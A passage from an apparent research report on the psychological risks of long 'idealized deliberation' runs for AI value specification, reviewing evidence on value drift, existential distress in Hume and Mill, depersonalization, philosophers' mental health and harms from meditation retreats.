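Young people's values change more than older people's. In the Dutch study, the correlation between people's values 12 years apart averaged 0.34 for millennials and 0.47 for baby boomers. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel (2026) found correlations between 0.30 and 0.56 over just three years. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German surveys, one covering 18 years and the other 26, and found that all the values they studied kept changing up to about the age of 40. People came to care more about others, order and tradition, and less about success and power. Designers who wanted stable values might therefore choose a 50-year-old over a 25-year-old, although Hanson's argument about rigidity would count against this.

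Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found that people's more important values tended to be more stable than their less important ones. This is good news if an AI is to follow someone's values, because it would presumably give the most important ones the most weight.

### Fifty years and more

Researchers have tracked personality for longer than they have tracked values. Personality is a less direct guide to what someone would want an AI to do, but a person who becomes much more anxious or less considerate may also judge moral questions differently.

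*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared how 1,795 Americans described themselves in high school in 1960 and again 50 years later. Across ten traits, the average correlation between the two was 0.23, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. At 0.31, we would expect someone two standard deviations calmer than average at 16 to be only about 0.6 standard deviations calmer than average in their sixties.

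Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found even less stability. In about 1950, teachers rated 1,208 Scottish children on six characteristics, such as perseverance and originality. At 77, 174 of them rated themselves on the same six. None of the simple correlations was statistically significant, though the researchers found some stability in how steady people's moods were when they used a more complex model that allowed for differences between raters.

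Damian and colleagues suspect that the method, not the extra 13 years, caused this result. Only one question measured each characteristic, and a teacher rated the participants when they were 14. A teacher and a pupil might disagree even on the same day. The 174 participants were also unusual. As children, they had been more dependable and had scored higher on intelligence tests than the rest.

Both studies started with teenagers, but the person in idealized deliberation would be an adult. Harris and colleagues describe an older study of men who took a personality test in middle age and again 30 years later, at an average age of 77. Correlations between the two tests ranged from 0.28 to 0.74 across 13 scales. This suggests adults are considerably more stable, although the study couldn't measure change in people who died or dropped out before the second test.

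### What a correlation misses

Rank-order correlation compares people with one another, so it misses any change that everyone shares. If everyone in a study became crueller by the same amount, the correlation would still be 1. The Americans in the 50-year study did change, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations per trait and mostly in the same direction. They became calmer, tidier and more considerate, and their sense of responsibility rose by 1.64 standard deviations.

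A single deliberator also has no rank relative to other people, so a more useful measure is whether their own values stay in the same order, for example whether they still put benevolence above security. Leijen and colleagues calculated this for each participant over 12 years. The average correlation was 0.61, but a quarter of people scored below 0.47, and at least one person's order almost completely reversed. Some of the extreme cases may reflect careless answers.

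Even this measure can make people look more consistent than they are, because most people have similar priorities. In the 50-year study, people's personality profiles in their sixties had an average correlation of 0.37 with their own teenage profiles. When Damian and colleagues paired the later profiles with those of random teenagers, the correlation was still 0.25. After they removed what people had in common, the correlations were 0.17 for the same person and 0.01 for random pairs, so some of what was distinctive about each person lasted, but not much.

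People may not expect these changes. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people between 18 and 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. People of all ages thought they had changed a lot in the past decade but would change relatively little in the next.

The illusion may be smaller than it looks, because people may exaggerate how much they have changed and because predicting no change can be reasonable. Suppose someone is certain they will become either one point more traditional or one point less, and thinks both equally likely. Their best single guess is no change. Still, a volunteer's sincere promise to care about the same things in 50 years is weak evidence that they will.

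### Two ways to extrapolate

To estimate what would happen over centuries, we need a yearly rate of change. The Dutch measurements were two years apart on average, so the fall from 0.533 to 0.441 took about ten more years:

(0.441 / 0.533)^(1/10) ≈ 0.98.

If measurement error lowers both correlations by the same proportion, it cancels out. The simplest assumption is that this rate continues forever:

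r(t) = ρ^t

where t is the number of years and ρ is 0.98. The correlation with the person's original values is then 0.82 after 10 years and 0.13 after 100. After 1,000 years it is about two billionths, so the original values would tell us essentially nothing about the final ones.

The alternative is that part of a person never changes:

r(t) = a + (1 − a)ρ^t

Here a is the size of the stable core. If a is 0.5 and ρ is still 0.98, the correlation is 0.57 after 100 years and never falls below 0.5. A person's values after 1,000 years would then resemble their original values nearly as much as they did after 100.

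Some evidence supports a core. Damian and colleagues describe a 2005 analysis by Fraley and Roberts, who combined many personality studies and estimated that correlations starting in adolescence should level off at about 0.20. The 50-year figure of 0.23 is close to this prediction. But none of the studies that Fraley and Roberts used lasted more than 30 years, and a curve with no core can also pass through the 50-year result. The table compares two curves that both give the corrected figure of 0.31 after 50 years:

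| Years | No core, ρ = 0.977 | Core of 0.2, ρ = 0.961 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The curves differ little within a human lifetime. After ten years they are 0.05 apart, which is less than half the difference between millennials and baby boomers in the Dutch study. A large enough survey could measure a 0.05 difference, but researchers couldn't tell whether it came from a stable core or from people changing more slowly as they get older.

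A core could also be changing too slowly for anyone to notice. If it lost a tenth of a percent each year, it would shrink by 5 percent in 50 years but by 63 percent in 1,000.

We also don't know what keeps people stable. Damian and colleagues suggest that stability may come partly from genes and partly from people's habit of seeking out similar roles and surroundings. A simulated brain would keep the effects of genes on its structure, but the person would lose their job, neighbours and family unless they recreated them. They could also edit their own mind, which no participant in these studies could do. Either difference could make the rate of change much higher or lower than 2 percent a year.

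At that rate, drift within a two-hour run would be far too small to measure, though values might still shift through the notes that copies pass to each other. The extrapolation is mainly a problem for a single long run.

### Whether there is a right way to change

A low correlation doesn't show that anything went wrong. Most parents would be pleased if their teenager became calmer and more considerate, and idealized deliberation is meant to let people improve their views. But it is hard to distinguish improvement from drift.

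The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there may be no neutral way to idealize a person's values. He starts with the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. This would be easy to apply to a machine with a goal written in its code, because we could make the machine better informed and check that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such written goal. Their desires, habits and principles conflict, and idealization is supposed to turn these into a consistent set of values. It therefore can't start by holding the person's true values fixed, because on this view idealization determines what those values are.

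Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert them too. They would regard the change as brainwashing before reading the book and as insight afterwards. Anyone describing an idealized version of the altruist has to decide whether that version has read the book.

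He considers three ways to settle such questions:

- **Choose a procedure that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes**, such as giving them all the relevant information. But someone who knows everything may still feel torn between two things they want, and the order in which they learned the facts may affect which one they choose.
- **Use the procedure the person prefers now.** They may have no clear preference, or may prefer a bad procedure. Some people would happily lock in their present beliefs before learning anything new.
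- **Use the procedure their idealized self would prefer.** This is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who the idealized self is. It is also too easy to satisfy, since anyone who could brainwash a person could probably make them approve of the brainwashing.

If the result of a person's deliberation is supposed to define what is good for them, any stopping point seems arbitrary, and adding more time doesn't change that. Even if ten copies of the person thought for a thousand years and checked every step, Carlsmith would still wonder why the designers hadn't used a hundred copies or a billion years.

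Carlsmith can still treat some choices as mistakes, even if his plausible idealized selves disagree about much. For example, probably none of them would devote their lives to eating bricks. He suggests treating idealized selves as advisers and accepting that people must eventually choose for themselves which advice to follow. This is sensible for someone making their own decisions, but it doesn't suit the 2012 proposal, in which nobody outside the deliberation can reject the advice.

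### Whether different paths meet

Carlsmith's problem would matter much less if all reasonable procedures led to similar values. Christiano has taken this more hopeful view. In a discussion of his research agenda, he agreed that a person who deliberates by writing would end up with somewhat different values from one who talks to themselves. But he expected this path-dependence to be "starkest at the beginning" and to decay towards zero.

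Christiano was more cautious in a later reply to Carlsmith. He agreed that asking what an idealized self would think works better as a rule of thumb than as a definition. He hoped that people could idealize themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next, but said that even simple early steps involve value judgments and could change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

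Early choices can have the largest effects, and those effects can be permanent. An urn starts with one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The first few draws change the proportions a lot and the thousandth hardly changes them, so the proportions in every urn eventually settle. But they can settle anywhere between all red and all blue, with every proportion equally likely. If the person instead adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn each time, every urn ends up close to half red and half blue.

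Someone who deliberates alone sees only one urn, so even if their values haven't moved for a century, they can't tell whether other versions of themselves would have ended up in the same place. In Tesser's account of thinking, most new inferences agree with the opinion a person already has, which resembles the first urn. Deliberately considering the opposite is more like the second. So which urn long moral reflection resembles may depend on how the person goes about it.

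Researchers have recently considered the same question for whole civilisations. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) responds to the objection that the effects of our actions will eventually fade. Forethought's summary of that paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could make such effects last, including the first immortal beings and the ability to change oneself in significant and lasting ways. Its author isn't very confident that these things will happen. But a person in one long run of deliberation would be effectively immortal from the start, and could probably learn to edit their own mind. If they removed their capacity for doubt in the tenth year, a change that happened by chance in the first decade could become permanent.

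This argument is about what could prevent convergence and doesn't establish how common convergence would be. Nobody has had groups of people reflect on morality for decades in different ways and then checked whether they agreed.

Christiano and Dai both treat the problem as open. In a comment on Dai's post about whether an AI could safely learn to be helpful, Christiano granted that his approach, even if it worked, would leave "important and unsolved" questions, including whether people can avoid value drift while they deliberate. In a later discussion, Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that the loss would be about 20 percent, half of it from failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid.

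These are guesses about society, and neither had data to settle the matter. They disagreed partly about what corrects mistakes. Dai suspected that people reason as well as they do only because they have to compete, and that without competition their standards of reasoning would drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano was more optimistic, but he also found it scary to lose competition as a check on people's thinking. The person in one long run has no competitors, and nothing bad happens to them if they adopt a foolish theory in the 30th year and keep it.

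### Telling drift from growth

Suppose the designers can't assume that different paths meet. They then need some test for whether a particular change counts as drift.

They could ask **the person's earlier self**. This test would count the egoist novel's effect as drift, because the altruist would reject the result. But it would also count a lot of moral progress as drift, since someone who grew up thinking slavery was normal might reject a later self who wanted to abolish it. After several centuries, the earlier self might also reject a change only because they don't understand it. Carlsmith imagines a hugely enlarged version of himself who wants to fill the world with something that is "kind of like happiness" but that he can't explain to the original.

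Asking the later self has the opposite weakness. The converted egoist approves of the conversion, but so would a successfully brainwashed person. The later self's disapproval is more useful. If someone wishes they had never changed, as people with addictions often do, that is good evidence of drift.

A commenter on Carlsmith's argument suggested sending copies into a locked room to explore a dangerous line of thought. A supervising copy would read their conclusions only if they passed a lie-detector test while saying they had found nothing harmful. The test would expose a copy that knew it was passing on something dangerous, but a copy that had sincerely become an egoist would pass.

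The definition of value drift suggests a third test: whether the person would approve of **the process** that changed their values if they understood it. This test allows people to reach conclusions that would have surprised them, but rules out changes caused by exhaustion, threats or flattery. It works well when the cause is clearly unrelated to the merits of the new view. For example, someone who lost interest in animal welfare because thinking about it had become tedious would probably not consider that a good reason.

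The novel is a harder case. An altruist who didn't know the book's effect would see nothing wrong with reading a book that contained no falsehoods. If they did know, they might object to the process only because they disliked the result, which would make this test the same as the first.

Another weakness of approving changes in small steps, as Christiano suggested, is that they can add up to a large change. If the person compared their values with last year's every January, and accepted the change if the correlation was at least 0.98, they could approve every step for a century and end up with a correlation of 0.13 with their original values. Each year they would be judging by slightly altered standards. Also comparing them with the original saved state would show how far they had moved, but not whether they had been right to move.

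The designers could combine these tests. Before the run, the person could list the influences they would reject whatever the outcome, such as drugs, threats or irreversible brain edits. During the run, copies of the person saved at different ages could examine large changes and ask for the reasons. The designers could also start several runs from the same saved state and give each person the same books in a different order. If these people ended up with very different values, the designers would know that reading order had affected the outcome. Agreement among them would be moderately reassuring, though they might all have kept a prejudice that the original person had.

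## Distress from existential and philosophical questions

The person in these proposals would have to think about ethics, death, consciousness and the fate of the world, perhaps for years. David Hume and John Stuart Mill each described a crisis that they blamed partly on too much thinking, and some psychiatric patients can't stop asking whether life has any point. But distress also leads people to ask such questions, and there is little evidence that decades of philosophy usually make people ill.

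### Hume's evening and Mill's two years

Hume described his crisis in *Conclusion of this book*, the last section of Book I of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He had argued that people's most basic ways of reasoning contradict one another, and that following reason strictly would leave them with no beliefs. Concentrating on these contradictions had "heated my brain", he wrote, until no opinion seemed more likely than any other. He felt like a monster whom society had expelled.

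Hume couldn't argue himself out of this "philosophical melancholy and delirium". Instead he had dinner, played backgammon and talked with his friends. After three or four hours his speculations seemed "cold, and strain'd, and ridiculous", and he was ready to throw his books into the fire. When he later tired of company, he became curious about morality and government again and went back to work.

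Solitude seems to have contributed as much as the arguments did. Hume noticed that his opinions "loosen and fall of themselves" when nobody else approved of them, which is a bad sign for someone who must deliberate alone. His recovery also makes his judgment harder to rely on. He felt better after dinner without having found a mistake in his arguments, so an AI following his conclusions would have received different answers before and after the meal, with no new evidence in between. A copy with a two-hour limit wouldn't have time to recover this way, and although its despair would end with the run, the copy above would still receive the answer it gave.

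Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that Hume pauses here to ask whether his results might frustrate his wish to continue studying human nature. The story of the backgammon game helps him answer that question, so the passage shouldn't be read as a diary.

Mill gave a longer account in his *Autobiography* (1873). Since his teens he had wanted to reform the world, and he expected this work to make him happy. In the autumn of 1826, when he was 20 and already in a dull mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all his reforms succeeded at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and felt that he had nothing left to live for.

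Mill blamed his education. He believed that people come to care about things by associating them with pleasure, and that his teachers had used praise and blame to make him associate pleasure with the good of humanity. Analysis separates ideas that have no natural connection, so he thought his constant analysing had worn these feelings away. He knew that caring about others would make him happy, but knowing this did not give him the feeling.

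About half a year later, he cried while reading a scene in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family. This convinced him that he could still feel. He had several relapses, some lasting many months, and credited his full recovery to Wordsworth's poems, which he first read with pleasure in the autumn of 1828.

The crisis also changed Mill's views. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but now thought that people could find it only by aiming at something else, such as other people's happiness or an art. He also placed much more importance on cultivating feelings. He still held the new theory of happiness when he wrote the *Autobiography* decades later, so by his own later judgment the change was growth rather than drift. But if designers had saved his mental state in the winter of 1826, the copy would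 have expected no joy from any future they could offer.

They might not have noticed, either, since Mill kept working by force of habit and gave several speeches that he could hardly remember afterwards. His account may also leave out causes that he preferred not to discuss. Austin, in *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness*, calls Mill's *Autobiography* "notoriously guarded" and notes that Mill cut emotional passages about his father from an earlier draft.

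### When the questions are a symptom

Mill's low mood came before his question, and the same may be true of many people who become preoccupied with the meaning of life. *I was very sad, but not depressed* compares major depression with adjustment disorder, an unusually strong reaction to a stressful event. People with adjustment disorder kept thinking about the event and how to deal with it, while the thoughts of people with depression turned to existence itself. One patient with depression recalled, "I only thought about the meaning of life", and not about money or family troubles. A survey that found more depression among people who think about the meaning of life wouldn't show whether the depression or the thinking came first.

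Rumination means going over the same distressing thoughts repeatedly without resolving them. In *The lifeworld of people who ruminate* (2026), clinicians who treat depression with magnetic brain stimulation report that their patients often feel better but go on ruminating. One patient, who had studied psychology, couldn't stop thinking about her high neuroticism score because she knew the trait was stable. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a good mood wouldn't prove that a person's deliberation was healthy.

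Rumination can look like deliberation, since in both a person returns to a hard question and is dissatisfied with every answer. The person's notes might help to tell them apart, because someone who is deliberating should eventually add a new argument or rule something out, whereas rumination may fill a month of notes with the same thoughts.

Depression would also make the person worse at the job. *Lost in Speech* describes evidence that depression impairs basic executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and control their attention. The paper also describes how depressed people can lose the sense that anything could matter to them, and a person choosing between possible futures needs to be able to imagine wanting one of them.

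### Feeling that the world is unreal

Thinking for a long time about consciousness or scepticism might also make someone feel detached from reality. Psychiatrists distinguish depersonalization, in which people feel detached from their own thoughts, emotions or body, from derealization, in which their surroundings seem foggy, dreamlike or fake. *A cross-sectional survey on depersonalization/derealization and meditation-induced alterations of the self* (2026) quotes a patient who described "a world I recognise but don't feel".

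These people know that the world is real, so they aren't delusional, but knowing this is part of what makes the feeling so disturbing. A participant in *Difficulties following naturalistic psychedelic use and associations with adverse childhood experiences* felt for about three weeks that nothing was real "even though I knew logically it was". Such a person might still reason correctly about whether other people exist but find it hard to care what happens to them.

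About 70 percent of people have a brief episode of depersonalization or derealization at some point in their lives, according to *Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*. In *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*, Yang, Millman and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 1 percent of the general population has the lasting disorder, compared with around 50 percent of people with depression and between 25 and 54 percent of people who have suffered interpersonal abuse. The usual triggers are trauma, severe stress, cannabis and neurological illness. Philosophy isn't among them, though few researchers may have looked for it.

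### Ontological shock

Some people lose their whole picture of reality within hours, and researchers call the resulting disorientation ontological shock, a term from the theologian Paul Tillich. In *Navigating groundlessness*, Argyri, Evans and colleagues (2025) started from a survey of 608 people who had difficulties lasting more than a day after a psychedelic experience. They picked out the 102 whose answers described existential struggle, such as confusion about what was real or a loss of meaning, and interviewed 28 of those who had volunteered. They analysed 26 of the interviews, which lasted 40 to 95 minutes.

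Fifteen of the 26 people described derealization or doubts about reality. Twelve couldn't stop trying to make sense of what had happened, 11 had serious trouble working or studying, and five described hopelessness or suicidal thoughts. Eight moved from atheism and materialism to a spiritual view of the world, while two became more sceptical. One woman who was an atheist at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic had become a Buddhist nun by the end of it.

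Almost all of them (22) said they had got better partly by "grounding" themselves, which included yoga, swimming, walking barefoot and spending time with animals. Several had to give up on finding an answer. One man said he had treated the experience as a philosophical exploration, and now tried to stop himself from figuring things out. This is much like what Hume did, although it took some of them years. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much the grounding helped and how much they would have recovered anyway.

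The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, because Argyri and colleagues chose people who had them. Only two of the 26 reported no significant personal difficulties before the experience, and many were going through a stressful period or a major change. A drug had also altered their brains, whereas a deliberator would reach a disturbing conclusion through argument, usually with time to get used to it.

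The interviews are more useful as evidence about what happens afterwards, when someone tries to resolve the distress by thinking. *Practitioner perspectives on extended difficulties and optimal support strategies following psychedelic experiences* describes clients who searched obsessively for answers about death, God and time, and became anxious when they sensed that there might not be any. Idealized deliberation would be bad for someone like this, because under the 2012 proposal they are supposed to continue until they have an answer. The designers could at least let the person answer "I don't know" and define what the AI should do in that case.

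### Do thoughts of death change judgment?

Thinking about death might change a person's judgements even when they seem calm. According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from the fear of death by defending the values of their culture. In the usual experiment, some people write about their own death and others about another topic, such as dental pain. After a short distraction, everyone rates an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the first essay more strongly. Researchers have reported effects of this kind in several hundred studies. If these findings are right, a deliberator who thought about mortality every day might become steadily more loyal to the customs they grew up with.

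*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated one of the best-known experiments with 2,220 people in 21 American laboratories. About half the laboratories designed their own version from the published description, and the rest followed a procedure the team had worked out with several of the original researchers. Neither group found the effect. Overall, people who had written about death preferred the pro-American essay by 0.07 standard deviations more than the others did (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17), a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

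Klein and colleagues didn't rule out the effect. They collected the data around the 2016 presidential election, and one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run the study then. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* also cites defenders of the theory who think flaws in the analysis could have hidden a real effect. But when other researchers reanalysed the data in many ways, most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect, as Bayesian Spectacles reports in *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. Other attempts to find the effect have also failed, including one with 784 Americans in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* and one with 895 Japanese adults by Otsubo and Yamaguchi (2023), in *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*.

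The writing task does seem to make people think of death. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 students in 22 laboratories and asked many of them to fill in the missing letters of words. Six of the words could be completed in a way related to death. For example, "coff_ _" could be "coffee" or "coffin". Students who had written about death produced 0.17 more death-related words on average. Rife and colleagues suggest that people can think about death without becoming more attached to their worldview.

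All of these experiments involved a few minutes of writing, so a year of thinking about extinction could have effects that they would miss. But the older studies are not a good reason to assume that it would distort a person's judgment.

### What happens to philosophers

Professional philosophers are an obvious group to study because many work on these questions for decades. In *Grad Program Data*, Jennings (2024) reports a survey of about 1,121 philosophy PhD students and recent graduates. Among current students, 36 percent reported a mental health condition, compared with 25 percent of graduates.

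Students in other subjects also do badly. Daily Nous' *Mental Health and Academia* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which 24 percent of doctoral researchers across fields had clinically significant symptoms of depression. In *Holding up a mirror*, a survey of academic psychologists, 21 percent of graduate students had elevated depression, compared with 6 percent of professors. These figures aren't directly comparable with the philosophers', which count conditions rather than current symptoms. Still, if the questions themselves caused the distress, professors who had spent 30 years on them should be worse off than students. The graduates in the survey of philosophers had all finished within the past decade, but they reported fewer conditions than the students did. Money worries and uncertain careers more likely explain the students' problems.

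Alternatively, the unhappiest philosophers may have left the field. Only about 15 percent of those Jennings contacted took part, and people with permanent academic jobs were overrepresented. Selection could also have the opposite effect if people prone to distress are more likely to study philosophy. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to follow the same people from before their first philosophy course until long after some of them had quit.

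In *The psychology of philosophy* (2021), Yaden and Anderson surveyed 314 professional philosophers, 264 of them professors, about their views on 30 philosophical questions and their well-being, including symptoms of depression and anxiety. Those with more symptoms and lower well-being were more likely to accept hard determinism, the view that people have no free will because earlier causes determine everything they do. This link remained statistically significant after a strict correction for the large number of comparisons.

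Believing that nobody has free will might be depressing, or depressed people might find the view more convincing because they already feel powerless. We can't tell from the survey which is true. If depression makes the view more convincing, a deliberator's mood could influence what they tell an AI about responsibility and punishment. But most bleak-sounding views showed no such pattern. Yaden and Anderson had expected philosophers who believed in God, free will and a non-physical mind to be happier, but found essentially no relationship (for satisfaction with life, r = −0.03).

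An experienced philosopher who has stayed well would be a reasonable choice for a long deliberation. Their record wouldn't guarantee much, since they have had regular breaks and a life outside philosophy, which a long deliberation might not allow.

### Distress that fits the facts

Some distress is a sensible response to what a person has learned. Suppose the deliberator discovers that a plan they had favoured for 20 years would have caused enormous suffering. They ought to be upset, and if they felt nothing, we might doubt that they had understood. The distress may improve their judgment by making them check the next plan more carefully. But it is harming their judgment if they decide that every plan is equally hopeless, or if they accept the next one without checking because they can't bear to keep thinking about the subject.

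Mill's crisis included both sorts of thinking. He worried that if reformers ended poverty and oppression, people might no longer enjoy life, because their pleasures had depended on the struggle. Anyone deciding what future an AI should bring about needs to consider this, and a more contented man might never have thought of it. But he was also "seriously tormented" by the idea that composers would run out of melodies. He later compared himself to the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who feared that the sun would burn out.

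Hume's case is harder, because his sceptical arguments may have been correct. Feeling better made them easier to ignore without refuting them. He advised being as modest about one's doubts as about one's convictions. A deliberator could follow this advice by writing down each important argument, rereading it in a different mood, and relying only on those that were convincing both times. This would catch conclusions that came from a low mood, but it might also reject some true ones that a cheerful person found too unpleasant to take seriously.

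The designers could edit the person's brain to prevent all distress. This would spare the person a great deal of suffering, but it could also bias them towards comfortable answers, and they would have no low moods in which to notice the bias.

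## Psychological harm on intensive meditation retreats

Meditation retreats are probably the closest that ordinary people come to a long deliberation. Participants, most of them healthy volunteers, turn their attention inward for many hours a day, usually in silence, for a few days to several months. Some have become psychotic or suicidal during or after a retreat, but nobody knows how often this happens. Studies that compare retreat participants with similar people who stayed home have found more benefit than harm.

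### A day on retreat

The day on an intensive meditation retreat may start at four in the morning. *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators* (Schlosser, Sparby and colleagues, 2019) describes long, frequent sessions in a secluded place, usually in silence and with little access to phones, the internet or books. Organisers often limit sleep, discourage vigorous exercise such as jogging, and change what people eat. Participants may also eat fewer meals than usual and sit still for long periods.

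An intensive meditation retreat combines inward attention with little sleep, little conversation and almost nothing else to do. If someone reacts badly, any of these could be the reason.

### Meditators who ran into difficulty

For *The varieties of contemplative experience* (2017), Lindahl, Fisher and colleagues interviewed 60 Western Buddhists, of whom 60 percent taught meditation and 43 percent had practised for more than 10,000 hours. The researchers sought out people who had had challenging or distressing experiences, so the interviews show what kinds of problems can occur but not how common they are.

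The interviewees described 59 kinds of experience, which the researchers sorted into seven groups, including changes in emotion, perception and the sense of self. The most common kind was fear, anxiety, panic or paranoia, which 82 percent reported, but 75 percent described positive emotions such as bliss. A third reported changes in executive functioning, such as trouble concentrating or remembering. A quarter lost their basic sense of self, and some of them felt that they no longer existed.

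Seventy-eight percent also reported a change in their motivation or goals, and 48 percent a change in their worldview. These two results may matter more than the others for idealized deliberation, because months of introspection might alter the values a person was chosen for. Such changes aren't necessarily harmful, and many Buddhists would consider them part of the purpose of meditating.

The difficulties typically lasted between one and three years, though they ranged from a few days to more than a decade. Seventy-three percent of the interviewees had moderate to severe impairment in at least one part of their lives. Seventeen percent reported suicidality, and 17 percent needed hospital treatment.

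For 72 percent, the difficulties began during or just after a retreat. Twelve percent ran into them within their first ten days of practice, and a quarter had already practised for more than ten years.

About two-thirds of the interviewees had no psychiatric history. The researchers had excluded people whose earlier psychological problems closely resembled the ones they blamed on meditation, which would have raised that share. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that meditation often harms healthy people.

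Meditation probably contributed to many of these problems. Sixty percent of the interviewees said their difficulties eased when they meditated less, and 61 percent said the difficulties returned when they resumed. This is better evidence than timing alone, though it depends on people's memories, and some may have recovered for other reasons.

### Why the estimates range from 1 to 97 percent

Surveys can show how common bad experiences are among meditators in general. *Adverse Events in Meditation Practices and Meditation-Based Therapies* (Farias, Maraldi and colleagues, 2020) reviews 83 studies. *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample* (Goldberg, Lam and colleagues, 2021) is based on a survey of 434 Americans who had meditated at least once. *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects* covers another 886 American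 meditators, and Schlosser and colleagues surveyed 1,232 people who meditated at least once a week.

| Source | What the figure counts | Share of meditators |
|---|---|---|
| Farias and colleagues | Adverse events in experiments | 3.7% |
| Farias and colleagues | Adverse events in observational studies | 33.2% |
| Schlosser and colleagues | Any particularly unpleasant experience | 25.6% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Any challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 32.3% |
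| Goldberg and colleagues | At least one symptom from a list | 50.0% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Any impairment | 10.6% |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Impairment for a month or longer | 1.2% |
| *Incidence and Predictors* | Any unusual experience | 96.6% |
| *Incidence and Predictors* | At least one symptom from a list | 78.3% |
| *Incidence and Predictors* | Any challenging, difficult or distressing experience | 31.4% |
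| *Incidence and Predictors* | Impairment | 9.1% |

Much of the variation in reported rates comes from what the surveys ask. The two American surveys got almost the same results when they asked about challenging experiences or impairment. Of the people who reported a bad experience to Goldberg and colleagues, 88 percent were still glad to have meditated.

Reported rates of harm also depend on how actively researchers look for it. More than 80 percent of randomised trials of mindfulness courses don't mention adverse effects, according to a review that Goldberg and colleagues cite. Lindahl and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers who rely on participants to volunteer problems may miss more than 95 percent of them. *Defining and Measuring Meditation-Related Adverse Effects in Mindfulness-Based Programs* describes a 44-question interview with 96 people after an eight-week course. Eighty-three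 percent reported at least one side effect, though the count included pleasant effects.

Most of these studies had no comparison group, so they can't show how many people would have felt anxious or slept badly anyway. In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 396 distressed adults who used a meditation app. Those who listened to the lessons but never completed a guided meditation reported bad experiences "as a result of meditation" about as often as those who had meditated. The two groups may have differed in other ways, and only 40 people reported a bad experience, but some people evidently blame meditation for distress it didn't cause.

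Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues (2026), in *Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 5,049 people to spend five or ten minutes either meditating or using the internet as usual. About 4 percent reported a distressing experience, and the odds were almost the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.05, confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47). Although this is strong evidence about ten-minute sessions, it is very weak evidence about ten-day retreats. Even the survey by Goldberg and colleagues included only 30 people who had been on a residential retreat.

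### Retreats with a comparison group

*Peak Experiences During Insight Mindfulness Meditation Retreats* (Hadash, Veksler and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 people on six-day retreats with 47 people from the same meditation community who stayed at home. The two groups were similar in age and meditation experience. Seventeen kinds of mostly pleasant experience, such as unusually deep peace, were more common on retreat. Fourteen kinds of mostly unpleasant experience, such as flashbacks and overwhelming sadness, were about equally common in both groups. Two weeks later, participants thought that even most of the unpleasant experiences had done them more good than harm.

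*The Effects of Intensive Mindfulness Meditation Training on Mental Health* similarly compares 89 people on retreat with 46 at home. Depression symptoms and brooding decreased more in the retreat group. The share of people whose mental health clearly got worse was no higher on retreat than at home, even among those who started with high levels of depression or anxiety.

These results seriously challenge the idea that retreats commonly harm people. They don't settle the matter, because people chose whether to go, and those who felt fragile may have stayed home. Six days is also short, and a study of this size could easily miss a rare breakdown.

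The Shamatha Project tested much longer retreats. *Shamatha* is a Buddhist practice of holding attention steadily on one thing, such as the breath. According to *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, the project followed 60 experienced meditators through three months of training. *Shifting Baselines* reports that one group went on retreat in Colorado in the spring of 2007 while the other waited. The waiting group flew in for the same tests at the beginning, middle and end of that retreat, arriving about three days early to adjust to the altitude, and had its own retreat that autumn.

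*Intensive training induces longitudinal changes in meditation state-related EEG oscillatory activity* reports that participants practised alone between five and six hours a day on average. They also met as a group twice a day and saw their teacher privately once a week.

The attention test resembled the clock test from the 1940s. *The Influence of Buddhist Meditation Traditions on the Autonomic System and Attention* describes how 29 participants watched 960 lines appear on a screen, one at a time. Nine in ten were long, and participants had to press a button for the short ones. Before the retreat, their ability to tell the lines apart fell most during the first half of the test. It fell less steeply when they retook the test halfway through the retreat, and the improvement lasted until the retreat ended. So months of practice may reduce the vigilance decrement, which would help anyone who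 has to check long arguments. The project also reported better emotional regulation and well-being.

But these 29 people had already meditated for an average of 2,668 hours, and anyone who reacted badly to meditation would probably have given up long before then. The project shows that experienced meditators with regular company and a teacher can benefit from a three-month intensive retreat, but it is much weaker evidence about how a beginner would fare alone.

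### Psychosis

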